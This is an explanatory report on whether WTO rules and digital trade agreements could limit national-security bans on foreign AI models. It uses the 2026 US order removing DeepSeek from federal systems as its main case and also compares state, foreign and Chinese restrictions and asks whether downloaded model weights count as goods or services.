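# Can trade law limit national-security bans on foreign AI models?

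## The question and the trade rules behind it

In late July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and buy no more of them. The order became public in October, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that Beijing opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security", as Chan reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (2026).

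China and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have accepted common rules on how they treat one another's goods, services and intellectual property. Some members have also signed separate treaties on digital trade. The question is whether any of these rules limits a government that cites national security to ban a foreign AI model.

### Hosted services and open weights

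The AI models at issue here are large language models. In practice, such a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on huge amounts of text. To answer a question, a computer loads the file, converts the user's words into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a reply, one fragment at a time. So anyone who wants an answer needs access to a machine that holds the file.

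With a hosted AI service, the model runs on the supplier's server. Users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the server sends back replies. The supplier keeps the weights, and can store what users send, change the model overnight, or cut off a customer or a whole country. A government that wants to end the service can order network operators to block the address, or app stores to drop the app. Determined users may find a way round the block, but they still need a live connection to the supplier. The US notice on DeepSeek focuses on this kind of use. According to Chan, its stated concerns include that the company's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could get access to sensitive US data.

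The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model on their own machines without sending what they type to the developer. If the licence permits, another company can also load the weights onto its own servers and sell access, so a customer might use a Chinese model hosted by an American company. DeepSeek offers both a hosted service and open weights, and its open models are widely available in the United States, mostly for free.

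Nobody can recall model weights once they have been downloaded. They run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't disable them remotely. They are also easy to copy, and each copy works as well as the original. If the developer takes down the download page, or a government orders a website to do so, existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. A government can still make it illegal to run the weights, but then it has to find them, which becomes harder once a software company has trained the model further on its own data, renamed it and built it into a product. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes such third-party products as a major tracking challenge even for the US order, which does not cover private computers or personal use.

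A government can therefore aim a ban at several different points. Four example bans mark out the range:

- **The agency ban:** government bodies may not use the model.
- **The hosted-service ban:** nobody in the country may use the supplier's servers.
- **The weights ban:** nobody may download or run the weights.
- **The derivative-product ban:** nobody may sell or use products built on the weights.

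Each of these is an embargo, which here means a government order that fully or partly stops people or organizations in its territory from obtaining or using a foreign model.

### A trade claim, step by step

A government that wants to challenge one of these bans has to build an argument in which every step holds.

1. The ban falls under a trade agreement that binds the government behind it.
2. The ban breaches a duty in that agreement.
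3. No exception in the agreement excuses the breach.
4. Someone with the right to complain obtains a ruling and has a way to enforce it.

The ban is lawful under that agreement if any of the first three steps fails. If only the fourth fails, the ban is unlawful but stays in place.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, the legal scholar Anupam Chander works through a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a country forbids insurers from automating decisions about what they cover. Local insurers use human staff, so the ban mostly burdens foreign companies that use AI. The country has promised to open its insurance market to foreign companies with local offices, which settles the first step. On the second, the companies' home government can argue that a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero, and that it favours local firms. The favouritism argument depends on whether insurance run by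 AI is "like" insurance run by people, and past rulings give little guidance on when services are alike.

The banning country might then try to justify the ban on public morals grounds, arguing that it offends human dignity for a machine to refuse someone insurance. The other side would reply that a milder rule could achieve the same aim. It could point to Germany, which allows automated insurance decisions but requires the company to offer human review of a refusal. Chander doesn't say which side would win, and he thinks the present rules leave substantial room for disagreement over whether any particular burden on AI trade is justified.

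### The agreements and the duties in them

Three WTO agreements could cover a ban. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments negotiated in 1947, covers goods. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) covers copyright, patents, trademarks and similar rights. Both took effect in 1995.

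All three require most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, which, despite its name, means treating trading partners equally. In goods, a country that lowers its tariff on Chilean apples must charge the same lower tariff on apples from New Zealand. In intellectual property, a country that gives Swiss watchmakers a quicker way to register a trademark must offer it to Japanese watchmakers too. A ban that names one country's models but not another's therefore raises an MFN issue. A large exception allows members of a free trade area or customs union to favour one another.

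National treatment means that once imports have crossed the border and any duty has been paid, a government must treat them no worse than local products, according to the WTO's 1998 guide to the treaty, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. For instance, a government may not put a higher sales tax on imported beer than on local beer.

GATT also steers governments towards using only tariffs for protection at the border. Each member has a schedule, which lists the maximum duties it promises to charge on particular goods. If its schedule caps the duty on bicycles at 10 per cent, it may charge 6 per cent but not 15. As a rule, it also may not limit imports to 10,000 bicycles a year, because Article XI of GATT generally prohibits quotas.

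For services, MFN applies in every sector that GATS covers, apart from exemptions that members listed when they joined. But a member owes national treatment only in the sectors it has chosen to open, subject to any limits it wrote down. The WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013) explains that a government that must treat foreign goods no worse than local ones can still hold them back with a tariff. For most services no tariff is possible, so a general duty of national treatment could amount to free entry, which hardly any government would have accepted.

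The same condition applies to market access, the duty not to impose quotas or similar limits. In a sector that a member has opened without reservation, this duty rules out six kinds of restriction, including caps on the number of suppliers, the value of their business and foreign shareholdings. For example, a country that has fully opened its banking sector may not limit the number of licensed banks to five. This holds even if the cap applies equally to local and foreign banks, which is why market access and national treatment are separate promises.

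A member's services schedule sets out what it has promised. It is harder to read than a list of tariffs because each sector has at least eight entries, one for market access and one for national treatment in each of four "modes" of supply.

- **Mode 1, cross-border supply:** an architect sends drawings to a client abroad.
- **Mode 2, consumption abroad:** a tourist stays in a foreign hotel.
- **Mode 3, commercial presence:** a foreign bank opens a branch.
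- **Mode 4, presence of natural persons:** a consultant travels to the client's country to do the work.

A user who sends a question to an AI server in another country is on the receiving end of mode 1.

An entry of "none" means that the member keeps no limitations, which is the fullest promise available. "Unbound" means that the member has promised nothing. The WTO guide gives the example of an imaginary country, Arcadia, whose entry for retailing under mode 1 is "unbound" except for mail order, where it is "none". Arcadia could not cap foreign mail-order sales, but it could still restrict other retail services from abroad. Under mode 3, it lets foreign retailers open businesses in the country but limits foreign ownership to 51 per cent.

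Where a GATS duty applies, it covers any government measure, whether it comes from a national ministry or a town council. A measure can be a law, a regulation, an administrative decision or a similar act.

### Excuses

A measure that breaches a trade rule can still be lawful if an exception covers it. The general exceptions, in Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of GATS, allow measures for aims such as protecting public morals and human health. For example, a country may keep out toys with poisonous paint, as long as it does not use safety as a pretext for protecting its own toymakers.

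The security exception is a separate clause in GATT, GATS and TRIPS. It lets a government break a trade rule to protect its essential security interests, for example by refusing to sell uranium to a hostile state. Much of the legal argument over AI bans is about who decides whether a ban meets the clause's conditions. If the clause is self-judging, meaning that the government invoking it is the only judge, a complaint can fail at the third step even if the breach is clear.

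### Who can complain, and what a ruling can require

Only governments can bring a WTO case, so DeepSeek could not sue the United States there. But as Chander points out, a company can press its home government to act.

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure. The complaining government first asks for talks. If the talks don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a panel of adjudicators to hear the case. The defending government can delay the panel by one meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, where all WTO members sit, but cannot block it. The body sets up the panel unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees not to.

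A panel has three members, or five if both sides agree. They are typically trade officials, lawyers or academics, and citizens of the countries in dispute may serve only if both sides consent. The panel reads submissions, holds hearings and can consult technical experts, which could matter in a case about software. It must make "an objective assessment" of the facts and of how the agreements apply to them. If it finds a breach, it must presume that the breach has harmed the complainant unless the defending government shows otherwise.

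If the panel rules against a ban, it can only recommend that the government bring the ban into line with the agreement. The government must then repeal or change the ban itself. The recommendation binds only after the Dispute Settlement Body adopts the panel's report, and an appeal delays adoption. This is a serious weakness because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

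Once a report is adopted, the loser gets a reasonable time to comply if it cannot do so at once. If an arbitrator sets the period, the guideline is no more than 15 months. After that, the winner can ask for compensation, which the loser is free to refuse. The winner can then seek permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits from the loser, up to the value of the harm it suffers. For example, if a country unlawfully keeps out its neighbour's beef, the neighbour may charge higher duties on that country's cheese, but the beef exporters receive no damages.

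### Why newer agreements may give a different answer

Governments negotiated the WTO agreements before products like DeepSeek existed, and neither the texts nor the members' schedules mention AI. Many members wrote their services promises using a 1991 United Nations classification, whose later revisions never became part of WTO law. Chander argues that GATS still covers AI because it applies to services whatever technology delivers them, but he concedes that it can be hard to tell which of the old headings an AI service belongs under. Newer digital trade agreements directly address matters such as data flows, source code and discrimination between digital products. A ban might therefore break a promise in one of these agreements but not at the WTO, or the reverse. These agreements may also word their security clauses differently and have their own dispute procedures, or none for some of their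 rules. Because their promises apply only between the governments that signed, one country may be able to challenge a ban that another cannot.

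## Which foreign AI models are restricted, and how

Most measures reported as bans on Chinese AI apply only to government computers, as the US order on DeepSeek does. China's own rules go further because they determine which AI services, foreign or domestic, can be offered to the public.

### What counts as an embargo

Several kinds of government order can amount to an embargo on a foreign model, and they differ mainly in who has to obey.

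Purchasing bans and device bans apply to the government. A purchasing ban prohibits agencies from buying a product, and a device ban prohibits staff from installing or opening it on official phones and laptops. A civil servant who can't use DeepSeek at work can still use it at home. Companies that sell to the government may also have to keep the product out of what they deliver.

App-store removals and server blocks both affect the general public, but server blocks restrict access more. If Apple and Google have to drop an app from their stores, new users can't easily install it, but existing users keep their copies and the website still works. Blocking the supplier's servers stops both the app and the website.

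A ban on transactions applies directly to dealings with the supplier. In 2024 the US Commerce Department used this kind of power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already installed there. The rules behind that decision define a transaction broadly enough to include installing or using software, so the department might be able to use them against downloaded model weights as well as paid services.

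When the Commerce Department puts a foreign company on its Entity List, the best-known American blacklist, US suppliers need hard-to-get licences to sell to it, as Stan (2026) explains in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Americans can generally still use what the company makes. The Chinese AI developer Zhipu is on the list, yet the weights of its newest open model are publicly available, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another congressional committee. A listing can hurt a developer, for instance by making it harder to buy chips, but it is an export control and doesn't count as an embargo in this report.

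Warnings and disclosure rules don't ban any models, but they can still deter customers, as can a ban that applies to someone else. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports experts' view that the federal order could influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. If a company drops a Chinese model out of caution, without being ordered to, its choice gives China's government little to challenge.

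### The US order on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dated its order 24 July 2026 but did not disclose it until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). DHS released a notice on 19 October, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it the next day. The notice includes the full text of the order, formally named Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an article on a little-known news site, quotes the order at length.

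The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which deals with risky technology in products the US government buys. The act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which under its own rules shares information about these risks and can recommend exclusion or removal orders (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021). An exclusion order bars a supplier from future purchases, and a removal order takes its products out of systems agencies already use. The council recommended action on DeepSeek, DHS reviewed the recommendation and the evidence, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued a combined exclusion and removal order.

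The purchasing ban took effect immediately and covers DeepSeek's affiliates and every purchasing channel agencies use, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must act at once on products already in their systems or ask for an exception. The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek in national security systems used for intelligence.

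The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Suppose an agency rents a program from an Ohio company to answer citizens' questions, and the program runs a DeepSeek model on servers in Ohio. The agency has to remove the program, even if none of its data ever goes to China. Read literally, "developed using" could also include software whose programmers asked DeepSeek for help with the code, even if the finished product doesn't run a DeepSeek model.

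Most of DHS's reasons concern the hosted service. Besides the risk that Chinese authorities could access servers in China, DHS warns that creating an account hands over personal information, that the company may track users' devices, and that officials' prompts could reveal sensitive data about Americans or government programmes. It also cites outside research that found serious security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of this would apply to the program in Ohio. The only stated reason that clearly would is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

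An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issue and show a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of its work. It must also describe any other safeguards it could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides. The notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the public learned of the order. The order encourages each agency to monitor its network traffic and control what data leaves its systems until it has finished removing DeepSeek.

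The United States has also applied the 2018 act to companies from outside China. The first public order under it, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in September 2025, covered Acronis AG, a Swiss software company. The order forbids contractors to supply Acronis products to the agencies concerned under new or modified contracts, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). A federal appeals court also relied on a broad reading of the act when it backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic, an American AI company, from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Washington could use both cases to argue that it applies the act to suppliers of any nationality, but the DeepSeek order names one Chinese company and its affiliates.

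Federal purchasing rules contain other bans that could affect Chinese AI developers. The GSA, the US government's central purchasing agency, lists orders under the 2018 act alongside bans on certain Chinese telecom equipment and on TikTok. The TikTok ban covers contractors' technology as well as the government's. The Defense Department also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies", separate from the Entity List. The department's contracting memo *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) tells officials to treat Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, as such a company for most purposes while a court considers a challenge.

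### Device bans by states and other governments

Several US states restricted DeepSeek well before the federal government did. By mid-February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had done so through executive action, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order of 11 February covers devices the state owns or leases and networks it owns or maintains. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* reports that the governor cited security flaws and the risk that the Chinese government could obtain user data.

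Virginia's ban covers civil servants but also contractors who use state equipment, and it bars everyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks. A visitor to a state office therefore can't use the app on the building's Wi-Fi, but can use it over a mobile connection.

Bills in Georgia and Kansas covered DeepSeek "and other Chinese AI models" on state devices. Because they single out models by country of origin, they conflict more obviously with most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment, if that duty applies, than a ban on one company would. A ban on one company can rest on evidence about that company, such as where it stores data.

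Outside the United States, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Australia ordered its government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products the same month. Taiwan's digital ministry had already told public agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use them. The Czech government banned DeepSeek in its public administration in July 2025. Privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany have also taken action over DeepSeek's handling of personal data, but privacy orders rest on different legal grounds from security bans.

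### What Washington has held back

In 2025 a US interagency committee approved a tougher step against DeepSeek, which was to add it to the Entity List along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that the committee considered security risks. Such approval normally leads to a listing. But by June 2026 the Trump administration still hadn't listed them because it feared raising tensions with Beijing, according to Stan, who cites a Reuters report. A senior State Department official had already accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

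In November 2026 the administration was considering a milder option, which would require US companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Under such a rule, a bank could keep a Chinese model in its customer service system but would have to tell its customers.

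Putting a developer like DeepSeek on the Entity List would limit what it can buy from Americans, while disclosure might leave it with fewer American users. Neither option would make it illegal to use its models.

### What Congress has proposed

The most detailed proposals came on 20 November 2026, in a joint report by the House committees on homeland security and on China. The committees began investigating in April with letters to companies that had built Chinese open-weight models into their products. They examined where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

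The committees compare Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that adapted and renamed models will be harder to remove. According to the report, American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.

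Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes the report's 12 recommendations. Two of them would restrict use:

- Chinese models could not do work under federal contracts.
- Chinese models could not perform sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The infrastructure proposal matters most for the trade question because private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure, while the July order controls only what the government runs on its own systems. Under the proposal, a power company that had never sold anything to the government might have to remove a Chinese model from a control room. Neither proposal would stop a restaurant chain from using the same model to take bookings.

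Other recommendations would make later restrictions easier to enforce. The committees want a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to launch an American open-weight programme. According to The Jerusalem Post, the two chairmen released a statement with the report asking the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. Such subsidies and purchasing preferences could also make it harder for foreign suppliers to compete, although they are not embargoes.

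Congress has several bills before it. A Senate bill, S.765, would require the White House budget office to write standards within 60 days for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. The July order already does much of this, but a later secretary could withdraw it, whereas only Congress could repeal a statute. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, and a congressional committee or chamber had advanced it by September 2026, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

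The broadest proposal is an older bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025. It would ban private citizens as well as agencies from importing AI technology developed in China, and it could make downloading a Chinese model's weights a crime.

### How China keeps foreign models out

China controls foreign AI services through general rules, so it doesn't need to ban each company by name. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice include general-purpose chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file details of their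 algorithms with the authorities.

The assessment covers political content as well as technical security. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce material that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system. Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, providers should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw a sample of these questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

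Chinese companies have to meet these requirements too, but foreign companies face further obstacles. They need any other permits required by Chinese law, and foreign investors must follow China's rules on foreign investment. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have network operators take "technical measures" against it. China's system of internet controls, often called the Great Firewall, already gave it the means to do this and has blocked foreign websites for many years. Users in mainland China can't normally reach ChatGPT.

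These barriers push foreign companies towards local partners. Apple built ChatGPT into its iPhone software for other markets, but Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China. OpenAI and Anthropic have also chosen not to offer their services in China, so lifting China's block would not by itself bring ChatGPT or Claude to Chinese users.

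The 2023 rules do not cover companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese engineering firm can therefore download the weights of an American open model and use them internally without filing anything under these rules. If it offers the model to the public as a chatbot, it has to go through the assessment.

A government that complained about China's barriers might first have to prove that a block exists and that the Chinese government is responsible for it, because China doesn't publish a list of the websites it blocks. China would not have this problem if it complained about the DeepSeek order, which is public and names a company, lists each agency's duties and gives reasons.

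### The four example bans in precise terms

Small changes in a ban's wording can change its legal treatment, so the four examples use fixed terms. In each, one WTO member bans the models of a single named company from another member, citing national security. Similar models from local companies and from other countries stay legal. A government could combine the bans, but each example contains only one.

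| Ban | What it forbids | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Agency ban | National government bodies may not buy the company's models or run them on official systems, whoever hosts them. | All private use, including by officials on their own devices. |
| Hosted-service ban | Nobody in the country may use the company's own servers. Internet providers must block them, and app stores must drop the app. | Running the weights locally, or using them on another company's servers. |
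| Weights ban | Nobody in the country may download, copy, host or run the weights. | Using the model on the company's own servers abroad. |
| Derivative-product ban | Nobody in the country may sell or use a product that contains the weights or a retrained version of them. | Running the original weights on their own, and selling software that programmers wrote with the model's help. |

The agency ban is the only one of the four that governments have clearly put into practice. The DeepSeek order is the closest real measure, but it goes further than the example by including third-party products. The state and foreign device bans are similar but narrower.

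China's blocking of foreign AI services is the closest match to the hosted-service ban. It affects users similarly, but China relies on general licensing and content rules and has not issued a public security order against a named supplier. Governments have issued such orders against other apps, but there is no known nationwide security ban on a foreign AI company's hosted service.

No existing measure bans a single foreign company's model weights. Senator Hawley's bill comes closest, but it would cover all AI technology from China.

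The derivative-product ban applies only within government, through the third-party clause of the DeepSeek order. No country is known to have applied one to its whole market. The House committees' proposal for critical infrastructure would extend it to part of the private sector. The US Commerce Department set a precedent in another industry in January 2025, when it banned the sale of new cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with the 2027 model year. A carmaker can comply by checking with its suppliers, but a software company may not know which model is used in a tool it bought.

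## Whether an AI model is a good, a service or neither

A government that complains about a weights ban first has to show which WTO agreement covers the weights, and much of the case depends on the answer. If the weights are goods, GATT applies. Its Article XI generally prohibits import bans and quotas, and it binds every member, even those that have made no commitments on AI. A ban on using the weights inside the country would also fall under GATT's national-treatment rule, which protects all imported products. The example ban leaves similar local models legal, so the banning government would probably need an exception.

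The complaint is weaker if the weights are a service. MFN still applies, but market access and national treatment bind a member only in the sectors it has opened, so a ban that is lawful in one country could breach another's commitments. According to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, a book chapter on online platforms and trade law, only about 30 per cent of members' market access commitments on cross-border services are free of limitations.

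Classification matters less for the agency ban, because both agreements largely leave governments free to choose what they buy for their own use.

### Three readings of a download

WTO members have known about this problem since 1998, when they asked their councils for goods and for services to study how electronic commerce fits the rules. Jose (2026) points out in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that the question is still open.

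One reading treats downloaded weights as a good, like software on a disc, because the file is the same either way and, as with other goods, the recipient no longer needs the supplier to use it. India and South Africa treated software in general this way in a 2020 paper, which listed films, printed matter, video games, software, and sound and music as types of "digitized goods". In 2018 Indonesia created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods sent electronically. It set the duty at zero, and has since agreed with the United States to abolish the heading.

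The main objection to treating an AI model as a good is that customs rules deal with objects. Chen (2025), in *生成式人工智能对跨境数字贸易国际法规制的挑战与中国因应*, a Chinese-language article on generative AI and trade law, notes that the tariff code for recorded discs covers only the physical disc. But a good doesn't have to be an object, since electricity has a tariff code too, and Chen suggests that governments could classify data flows by analogy. However, electricity crosses borders through metered cables, while customs officers would not notice someone downloading a model.

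*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives another reason to doubt the comparison with software. Programmers write a program's code by hand, whereas training sets the values of a model's weights, so copyright may not protect the weights. That would leave little basis for a claim under TRIPS. The weights could still be goods, because a good doesn't need copyright protection.

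The European Union has long argued that electronic transmissions can include services under GATS. On this reading, a developer that offers a download is supplying a computer service or a distribution service, even without a physical object. GATS covers any measure "affecting trade in services". WTO adjudicators read that phrase broadly and applied it to the EU's import rules for bananas, because those rules affected wholesalers. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, also takes services as its starting point and calls a general classification of generative AI as a good "legally and strategically untenable".

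A service normally involves somebody doing something for the customer, but the developer does nothing more once the file has arrived. If a company downloads a model in an hour and then runs it on its own machines for five years, classifying the model as a service fits the download much better than the years of use that follow.

The remaining possibility is that weights are a digital product that no WTO rule clearly covers. Jose reports that some governments oppose sorting electronic transmissions into goods, services or intellectual property at all, because they expect it to be complex and to create openings for protectionism. These governments don't necessarily believe that downloads escape the rules. A lawyer defending a ban could go further and argue that negotiators in the early 1990s never agreed to admit products they couldn't have imagined. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, an article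 in the Yale Journal of International Law, gives this argument some support by describing the existing agreements as inadequate for AI, although it is mainly about jobs.

But inadequate rules can still apply to AI models. GATS covers services in any sector, except those that governments supply in the exercise of their authority. Chander argues that a treaty term can cover later inventions if it is generic enough, and the Appellate Body took the same approach to online music. If a treaty covered only the products it names, a government could escape many of its obligations by waiting for new products to replace old ones.

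A downloaded model would most likely be treated as a service. WTO adjudicators have already treated electronic distribution as a service, and they have never treated a pure download as a good. However, a government challenging a ban on model weights may be able to bring claims under both GATT, which covers goods, and GATS, which covers services. In 1997 the Appellate Body applied GATT to a Canadian tax on advertising in certain magazines because the magazines were goods, even though advertising is a service.

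Any classification a government wins would also apply to its own measures. Chen wants China to argue for classifying each transaction by its commercial substance. One advantage Chen acknowledges is avoiding a rule that all AI is a service, which would expose China's own controls on data exports and algorithms to close scrutiny under GATS.

### One model in five forms

Chen focuses more on what gives a transaction its value than on the technology that delivers it. This approach works well for most ways a customer might get the same model.

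| Form | Agreement most likely to govern | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on a physical drive | GATT | The drive crosses the border as an object with a tariff code. |
| Weights downloaded free | GATS, but with serious doubt | No object crosses the border, and past cases treated online distribution as a service. |
| Paid programming interface | GATS | The supplier's servers do the work each time the customer sends a request. |
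| Phone app | GATS | The app mainly passes questions to a server and displays the replies. |
| Robot or car with the model inside | GATT | The customer buys a machine, and the model helps it work. |

A developer that ships model weights to a customer on a physical drive may have stronger legal protection than one that offers the same file for download. This could help a complainant. Banning only downloads would achieve very little, so an effective ban would also have to cover drives, and the complainant could challenge that part under GATT.

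The answer changes if the phone app contains a small model that runs on the phone itself, because the app then has more in common with downloaded weights. An order to remove an app also affects the app store, whose owner supplies its own service and may be from a third country.

Cars and robots can fall under both agreements. If a car recognizes pedestrians with a built-in model but sends spoken questions to a server abroad, banning the car affects trade in goods and blocking the server affects trade in services. In a hypothetical case from the World Economic Forum's *An Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence and International Trade* (2024), a Danish telecom company chooses a chatbot based on a Canadian model, buys a Chinese computer to run it, and breaks a new EU security law against Chinese AI products. China could complain about the computer under GATT even though the model isn't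 Chinese.

The derivative-product ban is harder to challenge when a local company makes the product. GATT's national treatment rule covers the use of imported goods, so a government that forbids local carmakers from using foreign brakes may breach it even though the finished cars are domestic. A complainant could make the same argument about a local software product built on foreign weights, but only if the weights themselves are a good. If they are a service, the complainant has to rely on a commitment in the banning government's services schedule.

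### When a product ban is a technical regulation

A ban on products that contain an AI model can also fall under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which applies only to goods. The agreement covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics, such as how much force a seat belt must withstand. A rule that no car may contain certain software could qualify as one, since in 2001 the Appellate Body treated a French ban on products containing asbestos as a technical regulation.

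In 2014, however, the Appellate Body overturned a finding that an EU ban on seal products was a technical regulation. The EU's rules depended largely on who had hunted the seals and why, which are not characteristics of the products themselves. A ban on cars whose software has a particular security flaw looks more like the asbestos case, but a ban based on which company the software comes from, such as the example derivative-product ban, looks more like the seal case.

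If the TBT agreement applies, the banning government must treat imports no worse than similar local products and must not restrict trade more than its aim requires. National security counts as a legitimate aim, but the complainant could still argue that inspecting the software, or cutting its connection to the developer, would be enough. The agreement doesn't cover specifications that governments write for their own purchases, so it probably wouldn't apply to the third-party clause in the US order on DeepSeek.

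### When the weights are free

DeepSeek charges nothing for its weights, so a government that bans them could argue that it has stopped no trade at all.

The argument that trade rules don't cover free products is weak under GATT. Article XI restricts import bans even on products nobody pays for, such as donated blankets, and national treatment covers distribution and use as well as sale.

GATS doesn't require a service to have a price. Its definition of supplying a service includes producing, distributing and delivering it, and a supplier can be a non-profit body. The only non-commercial services it excludes are those that governments supply in the exercise of their authority. A free chatbot is therefore a service, and a developer that publishes weights can at least argue that it is distributing one. The developer may also have a commercial reason to publish them, such as attracting users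 to its paid hosted service.

A foreign supplier and a border crossing are harder to identify when a model is shared openly. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, belongs to an American company. When someone in Texas downloads Chinese weights from a server in Virginia, the download doesn't cross a border. The developer's original upload may have crossed one, but the developer takes no part in what happens afterwards.

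Many developers have also given up control over who offers their models to customers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the top 500 models and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, which let other companies host a model without paying the developer or asking permission. Apache 2.0, the most common licence, covered 223 of the 500 models.

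Suppose an American company in Ohio sells other Americans access to a DeepSeek model in this way, and the United States then adopts the weights ban. The ban would end that business and deprive its customers of a cheap model. No foreign government could bring a WTO claim based on the company's losses, because GATS protects the services and suppliers of other members. The company could still challenge the ban in an American court.

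China could still try to complain on DeepSeek's behalf, arguing that the ban deprives the company of influence, user feedback and future paying customers. But if the model is treated as a service, China would have to identify a service that DeepSeek itself was supplying to the United States, and hosting in Ohio isn't one. If a company in Singapore were hosting the same model for American customers, Singapore might have a better case than China. If the model is treated as a good, China could simply say that the United States had banned a Chinese product.

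China wouldn't have to prove lost sales to win a trade case. But it would struggle to justify much retaliation, because the loss from a ban on a free model is hard to value.

The weights ban is therefore the hardest of the four to challenge under GATS. The hosted-service ban falls most easily under the agreement, because a foreign company is clearly supplying something across a border, often for money.

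### The moratorium on customs duties

For most of the time since 1998, WTO members also had an agreement to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties" on electronic transmissions. They renewed this moratorium roughly every two years, but it lapsed briefly after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003.

WTO members never defined "electronic transmission". Indonesia argued that the moratorium covered only the signal, so a government could still tax the film or program it carried. The EU, Japan and others thought the moratorium also covered the content, because nearly all the value is there. Under a middle view, it covered downloads of products once sold as physical goods, such as music and software, but left digital services to GATS.

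The moratorium lapsed again on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without a deal. The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years. Brazil cited AI and 3D printing as reasons to review the moratorium sooner, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the US trade representative's office blamed Brazil and Türkiye for blocking an agreement among 164 members.

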